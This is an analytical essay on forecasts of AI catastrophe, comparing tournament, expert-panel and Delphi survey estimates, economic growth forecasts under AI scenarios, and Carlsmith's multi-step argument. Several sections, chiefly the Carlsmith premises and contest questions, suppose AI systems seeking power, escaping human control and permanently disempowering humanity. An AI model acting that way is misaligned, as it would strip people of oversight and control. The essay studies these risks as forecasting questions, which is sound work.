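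Some of the survey's answers contradict each other. The median AI expert gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2070 but a 5% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 3.8% and 3%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so these medians would be impossible if everyone had answered consistently. About 26% of superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that AGI "will arise within the next 50 years", a period ending in 2072. Hadshar calls the forecasters' views inconsistent. The AGI figures pass the check, which is mildly reassuring about the medians but is little evidence that individual respondents answered carefully.

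### What the two groups still disagree about

The AI experts' unconditional estimate of extinction risk from AI is about nine times the superforecasters' (2% against 0.225%), and it is still six times as high when both groups assume AGI by 2070 (6% against 1%). Differences in when the groups expect AGI therefore don't fully explain why the experts see more risk.

The groups' own timelines lead to the same conclusion. If the AI experts accepted the superforecasters' 13% chance of AGI by 2070 but kept their own 6% risk of extinction given AGI, their chance of AGI followed by extinction would fall from 1.2% to 0.78%, still six times the superforecasters' 0.13%. The unclear wording can't easily explain the five-percentage-point gap between the groups either, because even the nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear weapons at only about 0.5%, a tenth of that gap.

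When the condition is transformative AI, the gap in risk estimates shrinks to threefold (3% against 1%). The groups differ more, by a factor of about four, on the probability that it will arrive by 2070 (15% against 3.8%). Whether they disagree more about the timeline or the danger therefore depends on which kind of AI the question specifies. Karger describes a similar pattern in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. The groups were fairly close on when an AI would pass a set of ability tests (2046 for AI experts and 2060 for superforecasters), but far apart on explosive economic growth. Karger suggests that superforecasters may expect society to adopt capable AI gradually and under regulation.

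A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute shows this more clearly. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The "concerned" group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive this century can't explain the gap, because the concerned group gave an 88% probability, and the skeptics 90%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The organizers chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much experts and superforecasters differ in general.

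Timing did matter in another way, because many of the skeptics apparently expected powerful AI this century but serious danger from it only later. When asked about the next 1,000 years, they gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction and the loss of at least half of humanity along with a large fall in wellbeing. The concerned group gave 40%. Conditioning on when AGI arrives doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it doesn't fix how long the harm takes to follow.

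The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might bring the groups' forecasts closer together. The best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, has since introduced a more systematic way to search for such questions.

### How the short-term AI forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities forecasters had assigned to the actual results on four tests.

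| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results cast doubt on the timelines more than on the conditional risks. Forecasters who underestimated AI progress up to 2025 may well have underestimated the chance of AGI by 2070 too. The 2022 superforecasters put that chance at 13%, while newer superforecaster answers on the LEAP panel imply about a 40% chance by 2047, though the two surveys define AGI differently and may have asked different people. If the 2022 superforecasters raised their chance of AGI by 2070 to 40% and kept their conditional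 risks of 1% with AGI and 0.11% without it, their overall estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would roughly double, from 0.225% to about 0.47%. Even if they became certain of AGI by 2070, it would rise only to 1%.

However, the 1% might not stay fixed. AGI by 2070 could mean AGI in 2030, which leaves 70 years for extinction to happen by 2100, or AGI in 2069, which leaves 31. Someone who comes to expect AGI early in that period has a reason to raise the conditional figure as well.

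The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, so the experts' better record on AI progress doesn't show that their higher risk estimates are right. Karger had expected this, because forecasting a test score draws on different knowledge from forecasting how governments and companies will handle AI over several decades.

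## Expert panels: forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

Assuming AGI by 2070 doesn't specify exactly when AGI arrives or what AI can do before then. The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent surveys define their conditions in more detail. Panelists read descriptions of AI at the end of 2030 after slow, moderate and rapid progress, then forecast outcomes such as economic growth or the risk of a global catastrophe in each scenario.

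### The three scenarios

Karger and colleagues print the full scenario descriptions with their study of AI's effects on the US economy. Each scenario covers five abilities: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency (carrying out long tasks independently) and robotics.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems | Runs labs with human assistants and quickly improves existing technology | Cuts years of research to months, weeks or days |
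| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | Unbeaten by any human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
| Agency | Plans and books a family vacation | Runs business projects lasting several days | Runs a company as well as a highly competent chief executive |
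| Cars | None can drive everywhere a person can | Robotaxis go wherever a human driver can | Robotaxis are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Home robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios describe what AI can do. Respondents had to judge for themselves how much laws, social norms or slow adoption would limit its use. An ability counts only if the AI costs no more than a 2025 professional would earn in the same time and is typically at least as dependable.

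Progress may well be uneven, so the survey asked for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice when a panel of experts picked the best overall match at the end of 2030. This probability is different from the share of experts who would pick the scenario. A reader accused the Forecasting Research Institute of confusing the two when it published its first LEAP results.

The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so assuming slow progress places no limit on AI in 2050 or 2100. "Slow" or "moderate" can be the right answer for 2030 even if AI matches the rapid description in 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute has separately asked LEAP's panelists when they expect the rapid scenario to arrive.

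### How the scenarios compare with AI at the end of 2026

Part of the slow scenario is already out of date, four years before its deadline. In that scenario, "AI systems rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems", and breakthroughs come almost entirely from human-run labs. By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and produced new results in theoretical computer science and cryptography. Progress in mathematics already resembles the rapid scenario, with AI solving in days problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

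Other abilities are less advanced. AI often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so it has probably reached the slow scenario's eight-hour mark. It has not clearly reached the moderate scenario's five-day mark, and it still does much real freelance work less well than professionals. Advances in mathematics and software are also not direct evidence about the rows on cars and household robots.

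A panel in 2030 could still choose "slow" as the best overall match if robots and everyday office work lag far behind. But the slow scenario doesn't describe a world where AI excels at some kinds of research while robots still struggle with kitchen tasks. Forecasts made under that scenario may not apply to such a world, especially forecasts of risk, because an AI that can do original research is more dangerous if misused than one that summarizes papers. LEAP's panelists gave the risk forecasts below in May and June 2026, before the largest of the mathematical results.

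### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of a global AI catastrophe by three dates. These are the median experts' answers.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

The institute's headline is that rapid progress goes with "a roughly 5x increase" in the probability. That fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twice as large. The scenarios themselves offer a likely reason. In 2030 one world has a capable assistant and the other has machines that match the best people, whereas by 2050 the slower world has had 20 years to catch up. Small probabilities also make unstable ratios. If the median for slow progress by 2030 had been 0.2% instead of 0.08%, the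 ratio would have been 5 there too. (Whether speeding up AI would itself multiply the risk by five is a separate question, because the two sets of futures may differ in other ways.)

The institute's summary gives catastrophe forecasts only for experts, and only for the slow and rapid scenarios. Experts consider the moderate scenario most likely, so the overall risk is hard to estimate without it. Karger and colleagues report that in February 2026 the median LEAP expert gave slow progress a probability of 24%, moderate 50% and rapid 20%. If we scale these to add up to 100% and assume that the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the law of total probability gives an overall risk of about 4% to 8% by 2100. This range is approximate because it combines medians from two surveys.

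Panelists also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause, and the Forecasting Research Institute used this to calculate how much of each person's total risk came from AI. The median share was about 30% under slow progress and 67% under rapid progress. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI, which leaves about 5 percentage points for everything else. Under slow progress, the AI risk was 2%. If that is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, which again leaves about 5 points. Experts therefore seem to think that rapid progress would increase the danger from AI without much reducing the danger from wars and pandemics.

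The boundary between the two kinds of danger isn't clear, however. Panelists who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share treated the other routes as substantial, separate risks. If a false alarm from an AI system started a nuclear war, the first group could count it as an AI catastrophe and the second as an ordinary nuclear war. Some of the disagreement about AI's share is therefore about how to classify disasters, and could remain even if the two groups agreed on how likely the disasters are.

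Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would be riskier because governments and societies would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to come first and lead governments to impose protective rules. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, meaning an AI event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Experts gave 62% and the public gave 35%.

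The experts also forecast democracy and crime under the scenarios. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the experts' overall forecast was that the number would stay at about two through 2040. Assuming rapid progress, they gave a 25% chance that it would reach at least four. They also expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 under rapid progress and $46 billion under slow progress, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025.

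The cybercrime forecasts already differ for 2026, at $31 billion under rapid progress and $25 billion under slow progress, although almost half of that year had passed when the survey closed. AI progress in 2030 can't affect fraud in 2026, so panelists presumably reasoned that a world on course for rapid progress would already have more capable AI, and therefore more AI-assisted fraud.

### Forecasts for the US economy

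Karger and colleagues asked the same people for overall and conditional forecasts in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average. The team invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. After checking who qualified, the team kept 69 economists and 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks. It also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team weighted their answers by experience and region. Only two of the economists came from the especially well-known group that the team had tried to recruit.

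On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. According to the summary by Karger and colleagues, the combined probability of moderate or rapid progress was 61% among economists, close to the 62% among AI experts, 55% among superforecasters and 59% among the public.

Respondents then forecast average annual growth in US output for two five-year periods. The rate over the five years to 2025 was 2.4%.

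| Median growth forecast | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues point to an apparent tension in these answers. Most economists expect AI to improve substantially, yet their overall growth forecast barely differs from the recent past. The conditional forecasts resolve it. For 2025–2029, the median economist expected growth of 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid. Weighting these by the average scenario probabilities gives:

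(0.39 × 2.0%) + (0.47 × 2.6%) + (0.14 × 3.3%) ≈ 2.5%

This matches their overall forecast. The economists expect better AI, but they think even the moderate scenario would raise growth only slightly above its recent rate. They explained that businesses took decades to make full use of earlier technologies such as electricity and computers. They also expected an aging population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips to hold growth back.

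Their forecast for the rapid scenario is still a large change. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the US economy 25% larger by 2050. The share of adults working or looking for work, now about 62%, would fall to 55% by 2050, compared with 58% in the overall forecast. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth instead of 75%. The economists were also much less sure of themselves. Their typical range for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, from a 10% chance of less to a 10% chance of more, ran from 1% to 7%. (The survey also asked how six policies would change growth and employment.)

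People who answer this many related questions can easily contradict themselves. Karger and colleagues checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and that their overall forecasts were consistent with their conditional ones. For example, a person's overall expected growth can't be higher than the growth they expect in the fastest-growing scenario. The team asked people who failed a check to reconsider. If they didn't, the team either removed or kept their forecasts, depending on which check they had failed. The corrections made little difference to the groups' results.

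Forecasts can also contradict each other less obviously, in their spread. Someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance, with median growth of 4% if it happens, must give at least a 25% chance to growth above 4% overall. If the same person's overall forecast gives only a 10% chance to growth above 3%, the answers are inconsistent. The paper's table shows this kind of contradiction in 6% to 16% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question, although its text gives 11% to 21%. Among the public, the share was as high as 42%. The team excluded these forecasts from the analysis that follows.

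### Where the disagreement comes from

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham reviewed forecasts of AI's economic effects and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, people who expect ordinary growth and people who expect explosive growth mostly agree about what very capable AI would do, but disagree about whether it is coming. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the growth forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean) into components.

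They began by fitting a bell curve to each economist's answers, one for growth overall and one for growth under rapid progress. From these two curves and the economist's probability of rapid progress, they worked out what the economist must expect if progress is *not* rapid. Then they pooled everyone's curves. Imagine picking a scenario at random according to the group's probabilities, then picking an economist, with those who think the scenario likelier having a better chance of selection, and finally drawing a growth rate from that economist's curve. The growth rates drawn in this way vary for several reasons, which the law of total variance separates. With Y for growth, R for the scenario, I for the economist and E for an average:

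Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

The first term is each economist's own uncertainty about growth once the scenario is known. The second is disagreement between economists about average growth in the same scenario. The third is the variation from not knowing which scenario will happen, which the team split into individual uncertainty and disagreement. The shares for growth in 2025–2029 were as follows.

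| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| An economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| An economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The last two rows make up 5.1% of the total before rounding. Most of the variation is ordinary uncertainty, but Cunningham's question is only about the two rows on disagreement. In those rows, disagreement about the economics accounts for about 50 times as much variation as disagreement about AI.

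The ratio is easier to understand in percentage points of growth. The shares imply that economists' probabilities of rapid progress typically differ from the average by about 8 percentage points, and that they expect growth to be about 1 point higher if it happens. Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress therefore moves a typical growth forecast by about 0.08 points (8% of 1 point), compared with about 0.6 points for disagreement about growth within a scenario.

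The method counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics, which biases the result against Cunningham. The team had full curves only for rapid progress and for growth overall, so it had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. But economists disagree most about AI when judging whether progress will be slow or moderate. The middle half of them gave slow progress a probability of anywhere from 17% to 60%, while for rapid progress the range was only 7% to 20%. The effect is probably small, because economists expect growth to be only 0.6 percentage points higher under moderate progress than under slow. Separating the two scenarios would move about 2% of the total variance from the economic side to the AI side, and disagreement about economics would still be several times larger than disagreement about AI.

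The results for 2045–2049 are similar, with 19.4% of the variance from disagreement within a scenario and 0.3% from disagreement about the scenario, but they are harder to interpret because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress by then may disagree about how AI will develop over the next 20 years, and the method counts this as disagreement about economics. The claim that experts differ mainly over economic effects is therefore better supported for the late 2020s than for the long run, although Karger and colleagues make it about both.

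They also acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different things when they read the same description. Some might have assumed brilliant software and poor robots, and others the reverse. The respondents' written explanations suggest that this wasn't common, because those who departed from the description usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

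Cunningham could still be right about a wider group of people. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. For this pair, disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about growth within each scenario accounts for 3%, as Cunningham would expect. The result depends on how much difference people think AI would make. The economists expect it to add about one percentage point to growth, so whether it arrives matters little to their forecasts. Its arrival is the main question for people who expect advanced AI to bring growth of 20% or 30%, but the survey included few of them. The analysis also capped growth at 10%, below what some of the AI experts had forecast.

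The survey's design may also have reduced disagreement. It displayed past growth rates prominently, which could have kept the economists' central forecasts close together.

### Whether believers in rapid progress expect more from it

If the people who consider rapid progress likely also expect it to have larger effects, a group's average forecast for the rapid scenario won't represent either them or the people who doubt it well. Karger and colleagues compared economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability with those who gave it a lower one. The first half had slightly higher overall growth forecasts and expected slightly fewer people to be in the labor force, but the two halves overlapped a great deal. A small gap would appear even if both halves agreed about every scenario, because the first half gives the rapid one more weight. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the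 two halves expect different effects from rapid progress.

The shortened version of the survey that LEAP's panel answered in February and March 2026 provides another comparison, this time between groups.

| LEAP group | Median probability of rapid progress | Median growth in 2025–2029, if rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts from industry and policy | 23% | 4.0% |
| Economists | 20% | 3.0% |
| Public | 20% | 3.8% |
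| Computer scientists | 15% | 5.0% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 3.5% |

How likely people think rapid progress is seems to reveal little about how much growth they expect from it. Computer scientists gave it one of the lowest probabilities but expected the most growth. LEAP's economists thought it twice as likely as the economists in the main study did (20% compared with a median of 10%), but forecast slightly lower growth if it happened (3.0% versus 3.3%). However, the two surveys drew on different people and ran at partly different times, and a pattern could exist among individuals without appearing between groups.

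### A panel that assumed a policy instead of a pace

The scenarios specify the pace of AI progress but not how governments and companies respond, which can influence how dangerous a given level of AI is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) instead specified the response and left the pace open. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79% of the experts completed all of them.

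The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this under two conditions. In "business as usual", governments and organizations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address them.

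| Average chance of catastrophic harm within five years | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 17% | 9% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five did, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

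These figures are far higher than LEAP's 0.08% and 1% for a global catastrophe by 2030, mainly because the Delphi study has a much lower threshold for "catastrophic". It counts more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. LEAP's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

Different definitions may not fully explain the gap between the two surveys' forecasts. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller AI disaster described above comes by 2031, if it comes at all. Multiplying this by their 62% chance that it comes by 2050 gives about 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave higher probabilities than that to each of several individual risks by 2030, despite a much higher threshold for deaths. They could count damage that builds up over years and harms that nobody can price,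 while LEAP's question was about a single event. But Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

The two conditions are also much vaguer than LEAP's scenarios. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept them short because they feared that a specific budget would influence the answers without meaning much to the experts. One expert may have pictured voluntary safety testing and another an international treaty. The drop from 22% to 12% therefore reflects both how well the experts think mitigations work and which mitigations they assumed.

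Business as usual is also an assumption, so experts who expect new laws should have a different overall estimate. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, describes this scenario as "current trajectories", which a reader could easily take for a forecast. The overall risk need not lie between the two figures, because the two conditions don't cover every possibility. Governments could do far more than is pragmatic, or weaken existing protections.

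The Delphi experts estimated risk under two policy scenarios, so each had to factor in how fast they expected AI to progress. LEAP's panelists were given a pace to assume but had to guess how governments would respond. They thought rapid progress was dangerous largely because it would leave too little time for that response, so the benefit of mitigations probably depends on the pace. To measure this, a survey would have to ask the same people for the risk under each combination of pace and policy.

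## Risk arguments broken into steps, with the arrival of AGI as the first

Most of the forecasts described so far give the risk of catastrophe as a single figure, and respondents had to work out for themselves the route from capable AI to disaster. Some researchers instead spell out that route as a chain of events that begins with the technology becoming available. They estimate the probability of each event, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities to get the overall risk.

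Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the best-known argument of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The argument ends with AI systems permanently taking power from humanity by 2070, against their designers' intentions.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. This is a lower bar than most definitions of AGI set, because a system could meet it and still be bad at most jobs.

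| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
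| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication follows from the definition of conditional probability. For three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This holds however closely the events are related, but at each step the forecaster must imagine that all the earlier events have happened.

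The probabilities of Carlsmith's last five premises multiply to 7.9%, which is his estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2070 given that the systems are feasible by then. He encourages readers who disagree about the timeline to substitute their own figure for the first premise. With a 30% chance of feasibility, the total risk is 2.4%, and with 90% it is 7.1%.

The 8% is the risk given that the systems are feasible, which differs slightly from the risk "given AGI" because feasible systems might never be built. If the condition also includes strong incentives to build them, the figure rises to about 10%. All six premises must come true by 2070, so systems that become feasible in 2068 have only two years to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that a later deadline would raise the estimate.

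In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total from 5% to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Certainty about the first premise would raise the product only to 8%, so Carlsmith must also have become more worried about a later premise or about scenarios outside the chain. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That statement has no 2070 deadline, so it isn't a direct update of the 5%.

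### How other people filled in the steps

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen philosophers, AI researchers and others to review the argument and give their own probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The highest came from Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of its superforecasters about the same premises. The table shows some of the answers, with the probability of the first premise separate from the product of the later ones.

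| | Feasible by 2070 | Product of the later premises | Product of all premises | Stated overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 57% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 46% | 30% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 7.9% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 2% |
| David Wallace (no answer on the last premise) | 10% | 17% | 1.7% | 2% |
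| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters (medians, May 2023) | 80% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1% |

Wallace and the software engineer both put the risk at 2%. Wallace doubts that the systems will be feasible by 2070 but sees considerable danger if they are, while the engineer is nearly sure they will be feasible and expects people to keep them under control. Evidence that the technology was arriving early should therefore raise Wallace's estimate far more than the engineer's.

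The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did, and these multiply to 42% for them and 21% for Carlsmith. Their lower overall estimate comes entirely from the last three premises, where Carlsmith's figures multiply to 25% and theirs to 0.5%. Part of that gap is a moral disagreement. The median superforecaster gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which depends on how good a future run by AI would be. Without that premise, Carlsmith's probability of disempowerment is still about ten times theirs.

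Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the premises for the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, then revised it to about 4%. Shah found the argument broadly convincing, so his agreement with Carlsmith is weaker evidence than a skeptic's would be.

### Whether the products match direct estimates

Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether multiplying the probabilities of the steps gave them a different answer from estimating the probability of catastrophe directly. In the first round, in September 2022, 21 of them worked alone. For more than half, the overall estimate equals the product of their steps apart from rounding, probably because they calculated it that way. For others, the two figures differ widely. One superforecaster's steps multiply to about 0.007%, but the overall estimate was 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but the overall estimate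 was 15%. A third superforecaster's overall estimate was lower than the product, at 12% compared with 16%.

The group's medians, like the LEAP panel's, can't show whether people contradicted themselves. Only the individual answers can. In the first round, the product of the median estimates for the steps was 0.9%, higher than the median overall estimate of 0.3%. In May 2023, after team discussion and with more people taking part, the product was 0.2% and the median overall estimate was 1%. Since the two rounds point in opposite directions, the May figures are poor evidence that multiplying understates risk.

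The same superforecasters also answered a simpler pair of questions. They put the chance that AGI will exist by 2070 at 40% and, if it does, the chance that loss of control over it leads to an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6%. Their answers to Carlsmith's premises imply a risk of about 1.3% if the systems he describes are feasible by 2070 (the 1% overall risk divided by the 80% chance of feasibility). The two results are compatible, because the 6% covers an extra 130 years and concerns more capable systems. The superforecasters also thought Carlsmith's systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070.

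### Two prize contests that separated the date from the danger

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large prizes for essays that changed its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who then worked at the fund, published the probability estimates that entrants had to change.

| Question | Beckstead's estimate | Prize if an essay lowers it to | Prize if an essay raises it to |
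|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

An entry would earn $500,000 for reaching a threshold and $1.5 million for moving either of the first two estimates below 3% or above 75%. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed, and the fund's staff resigned, so Beckstead warned entrants that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

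Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest the next year. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) announced $225,000 in prizes for essays on either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability, given AGI by 2070, of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over an AGI system.

A funder has good reason to want both numbers, because they would affect its spending differently. Beckstead explained that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. If an essay showed that AGI was very unlikely to escape human control, the Future Fund could move money to its other main worry, that a few people might use AI to seize power. If an essay showed that AGI was very unlikely before 2043, loss of control could remain just as dangerous, but there would be more time to prepare. If the funder had only an estimate of overall risk, and it fell from 5% to 1%, the funder wouldn't know which of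 these was the reason.

In both contests, the answers to the two headline questions cannot be multiplied together, because the first question covers AGI by 2043 and the second assumes AGI by 2070. The calculation needs a probability of AGI by 2070, which can be reconstructed for Beckstead. Beckstead described a probability of AGI that declines steadily over the century, with about twice as much weight on the early years as on the last ones. Spreading the 60% over 2023 to 2100 in this way puts 19% before 2043, close to the stated 20%, and 41% before 2070. The chance of AGI by 2070 followed by catastrophe is then about 6% (41% × 15%), a little above Carlsmith's original 5%. This is consistent with Beckstead's description of Carlsmith's total as "perhaps somewhat low", although the 6% has no deadline for the catastrophe.

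Open Philanthropy's judges disagreed more about the risk of catastrophe than about when AGI would arrive. Their probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%, while their probabilities of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 ranged from about 5% to 50%. It awarded two first prizes of $50,000, one for an essay on each question. The essay on timing argued that financial markets aren't pricing in AGI within 30 years, and the essay on risk argued that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outpace its good behavior. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 award to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results it called the best recent challenge to its views.

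### What entrants found ambiguous

Readers of the Future Fund's announcement asked whether its dates were conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, for example through regulation or because of a war over AI. The announcement doesn't include an answer, although the answer affects the forecast, just as the surveys' assumption that science continues without disruption affects their forecasts.

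The risk question had a similar problem, because people may spend more on reducing the risk if they learn that it is high. The Future Fund itself was a large spender. One commenter thought it would be much easier to argue for a risk above 35% "as things stand" than in a forecast that included this response. An "as things stand" estimate, like one made under the "business as usual" condition in the Delphi study, is a warning about one possible future rather than a forecast of what will happen.

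The definition of AGI also affected the answer. The Future Fund meant AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that changed the world as profoundly as such AI would. (In the survey after the forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance under nearly the same definition.) Beckstead added that any AI that caused human extinction would count as AGI. A weaker system would therefore meet the condition by killing everyone, which raises the conditional risk. The effect is small if only very capable AI could cause extinction.

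Both contests asked only about loss of control. One entry to the Open Philanthropy contest gave a 5.7% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control and a further 6.0% from other causes involving AGI, such as people misusing it. On those figures, the contest question covers slightly less than half of the total risk.

### Why multiplied steps can come out too low

Soares objects that a long chain of steps gives a low probability almost regardless of its subject. A forecaster who wants to seem reasonably uncertain may say something like 50% at each step, which gives 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Soares's own quick guesses about AI gave 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

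The underlying mistake is failing to update on the earlier steps. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to handle AI competently, middlingly or incompetently. Each of three steps toward disaster has a 10% chance in the first case, 50% in the second and 90% in the third. Before anything happens, each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%.

But if the first step happens, the world is probably one of the less competent ones, so the chance of the second step rises to 71%. If that happens too, the chance of the third rises to 80%. The correct answer is 50% × 71% × 80%, or 28.5%, more than twice the naive product. The chain rule is valid here, but the forecaster gave 50% for all three steps when the second and third figures should have been conditional on the earlier steps.

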